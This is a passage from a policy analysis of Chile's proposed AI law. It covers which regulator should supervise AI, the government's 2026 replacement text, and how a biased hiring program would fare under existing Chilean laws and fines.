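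The Agency has not started hiring, so it is too early to say that it lacks technical staff. But since the government would not pay more than planned for data protection, it seems unlikely to also pay for a team of machine learning engineers unless Congress includes the money in the AI law.

The concern about introducing two new laws at once is stronger. If Congress passed the 2024 text and the government published it during 2027, it would take effect on the first working day of January 2028, about eleven weeks after Law 21.719. The Agency would still be working out how to handle its first data complaints. The Diario Financiero column predicts that, even without AI, the Agency will be one of the country's most powerful regulators, with authority over banks, hospitals, municipalities, employers and almost anyone else who handles personal data. Congress could ease the problem by delaying AI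 supervision by a year or two and starting with the bans.

### A dedicated authority or the existing regulators

In their 2023 motion, deputies proposed one alternative, a commission only for AI. For Chile in the next few years, this option looks weaker than the Agency. A better-designed commission could hire engineers from the start and would not have to choose between data complaints and AI cases, but it would need its own nominations, budget and rules. The Agency will take 34 months to go from publication to enforcement if the October 2027 date holds, and there is no obvious reason an AI authority would be faster.

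Sector regulators are more promising for cases like the electricity grid. They already have inspectors and know what a failure looks like in their field. Amunátegui and colleagues' warning about losing the criteria specific to each field supports using them, and the government's replacement text reportedly does too. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also generally leaves banks' systems to financial supervisors and AI in medical devices to the authorities that already oversee those products, while giving data protection authorities a role in areas such as policing and migration.

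Some AI systems are difficult to assign to a single regulator. A hiring program used by a bank, a supermarket and a university could fall under three different bodies, or under none that considered itself responsible. But such programs almost always process personal data, which is the Agency's area of expertise. The evidence therefore favours giving the Agency oversight of AI that makes decisions about people, and leaving AI that runs machines and infrastructure to sector regulators.

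Law 21.719 already requires the Agency to inform a company's regulator before suspending the company's data processing, so that the suspension does not harm customers. The AI bill could require the same before the Agency acts against a bank or a power company.

### Independence and the list of high-risk systems

The law would protect the Agency well from political pressure in individual cases. The government could not remove members because of a decision, overrule a fine or reward a loyal member with a second term. It could still apply pressure through the Agency's annual budget.

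The Agency depends on other bodies for the list of high-risk systems. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), the AI council would define the risk levels, but the 2024 text of the bill gives the Science Ministry the final say. For personal data, by contrast, the Agency can write general binding rules itself after a public consultation.

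The difference matters most when the State is the operator. Suppose a ministry used software to rank applicants for housing benefits, and the Science Ministry left that kind of software off the high-risk list. The Agency could investigate but would have no high-risk duties to enforce, because one part of the government had exempted another. Job security for the Agency's members would not prevent this.

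A delay in issuing the AI regulation could have the same effect as an exemption. The government had six months to issue the regulations under Law 21.719. It signed the one on companies' programmes for preventing infringements on 13 June 2025, the last day allowed, but Diario Oficial (2026) did not publish it until 9 September 2026, almost 21 months after the law. If the AI regulation took that long, the Agency would have little except the bans to enforce during its first nine to 21 months of AI supervision.

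The ministry could keep the final decision but be required to consult the Agency and respond to its views. Under Law 21.719, when the Agency plans a general rule that could affect the Transparency Council's work, it must already ask the council for a report, allow it thirty days, and address its opinion in the reasons for the rule. Congress could require the Science Ministry to consult the Agency in the same way whenever it adopts or changes the list, and let the Agency propose additions that the ministry would have to accept or refuse in writing.

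## The Senate and the government's replacement text, 2026

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as President in March 2026, while the bill was in the Senate, and his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, set out to rewrite it. Meanwhile, the Senate's science committee kept working on the old version. It discussed the bill on 15 June, according to CNC's *Movimientos proyectos semanas del 15 al 19 de junio* (2026), a weekly tracker from the national chamber of commerce. Four weeks later the committee had still not voted on the bill in general, according to CNC's *Movimientos proyectos semana del 13 al 17 de julio* (2026).

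### A different model

On 30 August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the government would replace the whole bill within days. Lincolao called the inherited text "incongruous" and objected that it followed European legislation, which emphasizes preventing risks and banning uses. Her version would draw on the approaches of the United States and Singapore and aim to attract investment and innovation.

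Both countries have relied mainly on existing laws and regulators to deal with AI. Singapore's guidance on AI is voluntary, but its data protection commission, which has existed since 2013, can fine a large company up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore. Chile's Agency had no council members in November 2026, so copying Singapore's light AI rules would not give Chile a working regulator like Singapore's.

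Experts consulted in early September for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) warned that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Later that month, Lincolao took a delegation to Washington, where they visited NASA and the White House. *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026) describes the trip as an effort to learn about other countries' experience with AI standards and governance.

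By 4 October it was clearer that the minister's new text would be more flexible and have no risk categories, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). She called the choice between innovation and safety false. She argued that a country that only observed would be a passenger, and said she wanted to allow development, testing and experimentation at every level.

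Dropping the categories would change supervision a great deal, because the duties and the three grades of fine in the 2024 text depend on them. The October announcement therefore already implied that the government would have to drop the old scale of fines or replace it with a new one.

### The committee votes without the promised text

Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the draft drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the ministry that manages the President's bills, the President's own advisers and the Finance Ministry. The objection that attracted the most attention was to Lincolao's proposal to let technology firms write off the full cost of their investments at once. The Finance Ministry rejected the idea, as T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 12 November. The dispute affected supervision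 mainly by delaying the text.

The committee had waited for the government's replacement text. When it did not arrive, the senators unanimously approved the existing bill in general, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), which reported the vote on 4 November. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, and its other members are Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. They provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments and expected the Science Ministry to file its proposal by then.

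The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the Agency or the fines, because the senators were not yet voting on the articles and knew that the government intended to replace them. A senator could vote yes whether they wanted European-style rules or almost no rules.

It is unclear whether the full Senate has voted on the bill. CNN Chile described it as ready for the floor, and Diario Financiero's summary of the replacement text, published on 7 December, does not mention a floor vote. The Senate normally approves a bill in general before its members file amendments to the articles, so the December deadline would make most sense if the full Senate had voted in November. But the committee's date was provisional, and a President can file amendments before or after the general vote.

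### The text of 4 December

The government filed its replacement on Friday 4 December, more than three months after promising it within days. This account of its contents relies on press reports. Olmos and Rivera, in Diario Financiero, describe a framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation, focuses on the State, and leaves sanctions to sectoral and general laws. Lincolao told the newspaper that the text "enshrines the freedom to innovate". Tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works remain open for debate, which suggests that the Finance Ministry has prevailed for now.

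The promise not to require prior authorisation changes little, since the 2024 text had no licensing step either. The important changes are the removal of the bill's own fines and, if the filed text follows Lincolao's October description, of the risk categories.

The reports do not cover every part of the bill, but some consequences follow from the parts they do cover:

| Part of the 2024 text | What the press reports | Likely consequence |
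|---|---|---|
| Risk levels and the list of high-risk systems | No risk categories, according to Lincolao in October | The Science Ministry would have no list to issue |
| Three grades of infringement and their fines | Sanctions left to other laws | No fine for breaking the AI law as such |
| The Agency's power to supervise AI | No details | The Agency would keep its powers over personal data in any case |
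| The AI council | No details | Its main job, proposing the list, would disappear |
| Procedure and illegality claim | No details | Each regulator would use its own procedure |
| Civil claims | No details | Victims could still sue under ordinary civil law |

The largest open question is whether the replacement text will keep the bans and penalize violations. The 2024 text prohibits software that infers employees' emotions, even if they consent. Law 21.719 generally allows a company to process biometric data with the person's express consent. If the replacement drops the ban, companies could be allowed to use this software on employees who expressly consent. If it keeps the ban without a penalty, a company could be punished only if the same conduct broke another law.

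The emphasis on the State could be an improvement. The rules on fining public bodies were among the weakest parts of the 2024 text, and several general laws already apply to these bodies. The administrative procedure law requires authorities to give reasons for decisions that affect people's rights, the transparency law lets citizens request documents, and Law 21.719 will allow the Agency to fine the head of an offending body personally. A ministry that used software to rank applicants for housing benefits would be subject to all three. An AI law that stated what a ministry must record and explain would add specific duties that could be enforced through these laws, while one that only listed principles would add very little.

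### A biased hiring program under existing laws

Private companies are a harder case. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The software was trained on the chain's past hires, most of whom were men, and it gives women lower scores. A qualified woman applies and is automatically rejected.

The consumer service, Sernac, could probably not help her. Consumer law forbids arbitrary discrimination by sellers, but she was not buying anything from the supermarket. If she had paid a job site for a premium account and the site's own ranking had discriminated against her, Sernac could investigate and sue, because she would be the site's customer. Since the 2018 reform, however, the courts impose the fines under consumer law, with a general maximum of 300 UTM.

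The labour inspectorate has a more relevant remit. The Labour Code prohibits distinctions based on sex, age, nationality and many other grounds if they damage equal opportunity in employment. Inspectors can enter workplaces, but the Code's clearest rule on recruitment concerns job offers that require a particular sex or age, and the supermarket's advertisement required neither. An inspector would have to show discrimination in a ranking that nobody outside the company had seen. The general maximum fine for a large company is 60 UTM, about $4,400 at October values.

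Labour courts have a special procedure for violations of fundamental rights that would suit this case well. Once a claimant presents sufficient signs of a violation, the employer must justify its conduct, so the claimant would not need to explain how the software works. The court can also order the employer to stop the conduct. But the procedure was designed for employees, it expressly excludes discriminatory job offers, and lawyers disagree about whether someone who never got the job can use it.

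The applicant could turn instead to the anti-discrimination law, Law 20.609 of 2012, which covers anyone. A civil judge can annul the discriminatory act, order the company not to repeat it and impose a fine of 5 to 50 UTM. As passed, the law does not let the judge award compensation in the same case, and the judge can fine a claimant whose accusation has no basis at all. The applicant must sue within 90 days of learning for certain about the discrimination, and no later than a year after it happened. She might also ask a court of appeals for constitutional protection, but she would have only 30 days to do so and the court could not award damages.

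Her biggest difficulty in any court would be getting evidence. One rejection doesn't prove bias, because the bias appears only when someone compares the scores of many men and women, and the company holds those scores.

The Agency could help with that. Law 21.719 gives people a right to an explanation and to human review when an automated decision significantly affects them. If the supermarket refused, the applicant could complain to the Agency, which could demand information and impose a fine. Three things limit this route:

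- It will not exist until October 2027 if the postponement holds. Until then, the data law of 1999 leaves people to enforce their rights in court.
- The Agency would be judging how the company handled data, and would have to find a breach of data rules in what is really a case of sex discrimination. The special protection for sensitive data would not cover the applicant's sex or age.
- The supermarket could argue that a recruiter made the final decision and only consulted the ranking.

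The maximum fines for much the same wrong differ enormously:

| Route | When it applies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Law 20.609, civil court | Arbitrary discrimination by anyone | 50 UTM ($3,700) |
| Labour inspectorate | Breach of the Labour Code by a large employer | 60 UTM ($4,400) |
| Consumer law, through the courts | The victim is a customer | 300 UTM ($22,000) |
| AI bill, 2024 text | Breach of high-risk duties, if hiring software is on the list | 10,000 UTM ($732,000) |
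| Law 21.719, the Agency | Very serious breach of data rules, first offence | 20,000 UTM ($1.46 million) |

The most serious gap is in oversight of the supplier. If it sold the same program to fifty employers, the labour inspectorate could visit all fifty and still have no obvious power over the supplier itself. The Agency could act against the supplier only over its handling of personal data. Under the 2024 text, the supplier would have had its own duties, and a single investigation of it could have dealt with a fault in the program.

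### The case for leaving sanctions to other laws

The government's best argument is that discrimination is already illegal whether a person or a program does it. A second set of fines would create disputes about which law applies, as the overlap between the 2024 text and Law 21.719 shows. A start-up would also have to study a new law, wait for a decree and guess its own risk level before testing a product that might harm nobody. *La carrera por regular la inteligencia artificial* (González, 2025), from the Universidad del Desarrollo's think tank, had already argued more generally that rigid rules could obstruct technology and that a lighter approach could still protect the public interest.

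A case in the United States gives this argument some support. In 2023 the federal employment discrimination agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company it had accused of programming its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The agency relied on the age discrimination law of 1967 and did not need a law on AI.

But that was an easy case, because the alleged bias was a simple age limit. The supermarket's software contains no rule against women, and finding its bias would require test data and statistical skill. The American agency also specialises in employment discrimination and can sue on behalf of a group of rejected applicants. Chile has no equivalent for job applicants.

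The argument about duplication is strongest where a capable regulator already inspects the same companies. A bank supervisor, for example, can examine a credit model along with the rest of a bank's risks.

### The case against

Critics can still object that somebody must be responsible for cases that fall between these bodies. A victim of the hiring program would have to choose among five routes, each with its own deadline, and each body could reasonably send her to another. No authority would collect complaints about one product across shops, banks and clinics, so a program could fail in all of them without anyone noticing the pattern.

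The uneven penalties are also a problem. A large company that risks a $4,400 penalty for biased hiring but $1.46 million for mishandling data will spend its compliance budget on data. Leaving sanctions to existing laws also means using amounts that Congress set for other purposes, often before anyone used software to reject thousands of people within hours.

Each new harm would need its own law. Congress is already working on one. In July 2026 the Chamber approved in general, with 128 votes, a separate bill against deepfakes that recognises a "right to digital integrity" and sets requirements for platforms and content creators, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Targeted bills can be clearer than a general AI law, but they come after the harm has become common enough to attract politicians' attention.

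For cases like the hiring program, the critics have the stronger argument, but Congress could repair the government's model while keeping most of it. It could raise the fines for discrimination in recruitment, extend the labour courts' special procedure to applicants, and name one body to receive complaints about AI, pass them to the right regulator and investigate suppliers. The Agency would be the obvious candidate, once it exists. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) argued in November that the debate should focus more on which model of governance protects people while building Chile's own AI capabilities, and less on whether those who want to speed up the technology or those who want to restrict it win. A single point of contact would serve both aims, since companies also need to know whom to ask.

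### The remaining steps

The bill still has a long way to go:

1. The full Senate must approve it in general, if it has not already done so.
2. The science committee votes on the replacement text and any other amendments, article by article. The finance committee examines the parts that cost public money.
3. The full Senate votes on the result.
4. The bill returns to the Chamber of Deputies, which can accept the Senate's changes by a simple majority of those present. If it rejects them, a joint committee of deputies and senators looks for a compromise, and both chambers vote on it.
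5. The President signs the bill or returns it with objections within 30 days. The law takes effect after publication, on whatever date the final text sets.

Congress must also consult the Supreme Court again if the new text changes the courts' powers. The Constitutional Court reviews some such provisions before the law is published.

The Constitution gives the government an advantage in these debates because only the President can propose new functions for a public body. Senators who wanted the Agency to supervise AI could not add that power to the replacement text themselves. They would have to persuade the government to propose it, or reject the replacement and keep what the Chamber approved in 2025. If the Chamber had already removed the Agency's general power to demand information, as seems likely, rejecting the replacement would not restore that power.

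Amendments must also relate to the central ideas of the original bill. Article 1 of the 2024 text already gives promoting AI as one of the bill's purposes, so opponents would probably fail if they argued that a law to free AI has little in common with one to regulate its risks.

The Chamber may not defend its own version either. Chile elected all 155 deputies in November 2025, a month after the Chamber passed the bill, so the deputies who receive the Senate's changes will not be the same group that voted for the fines.
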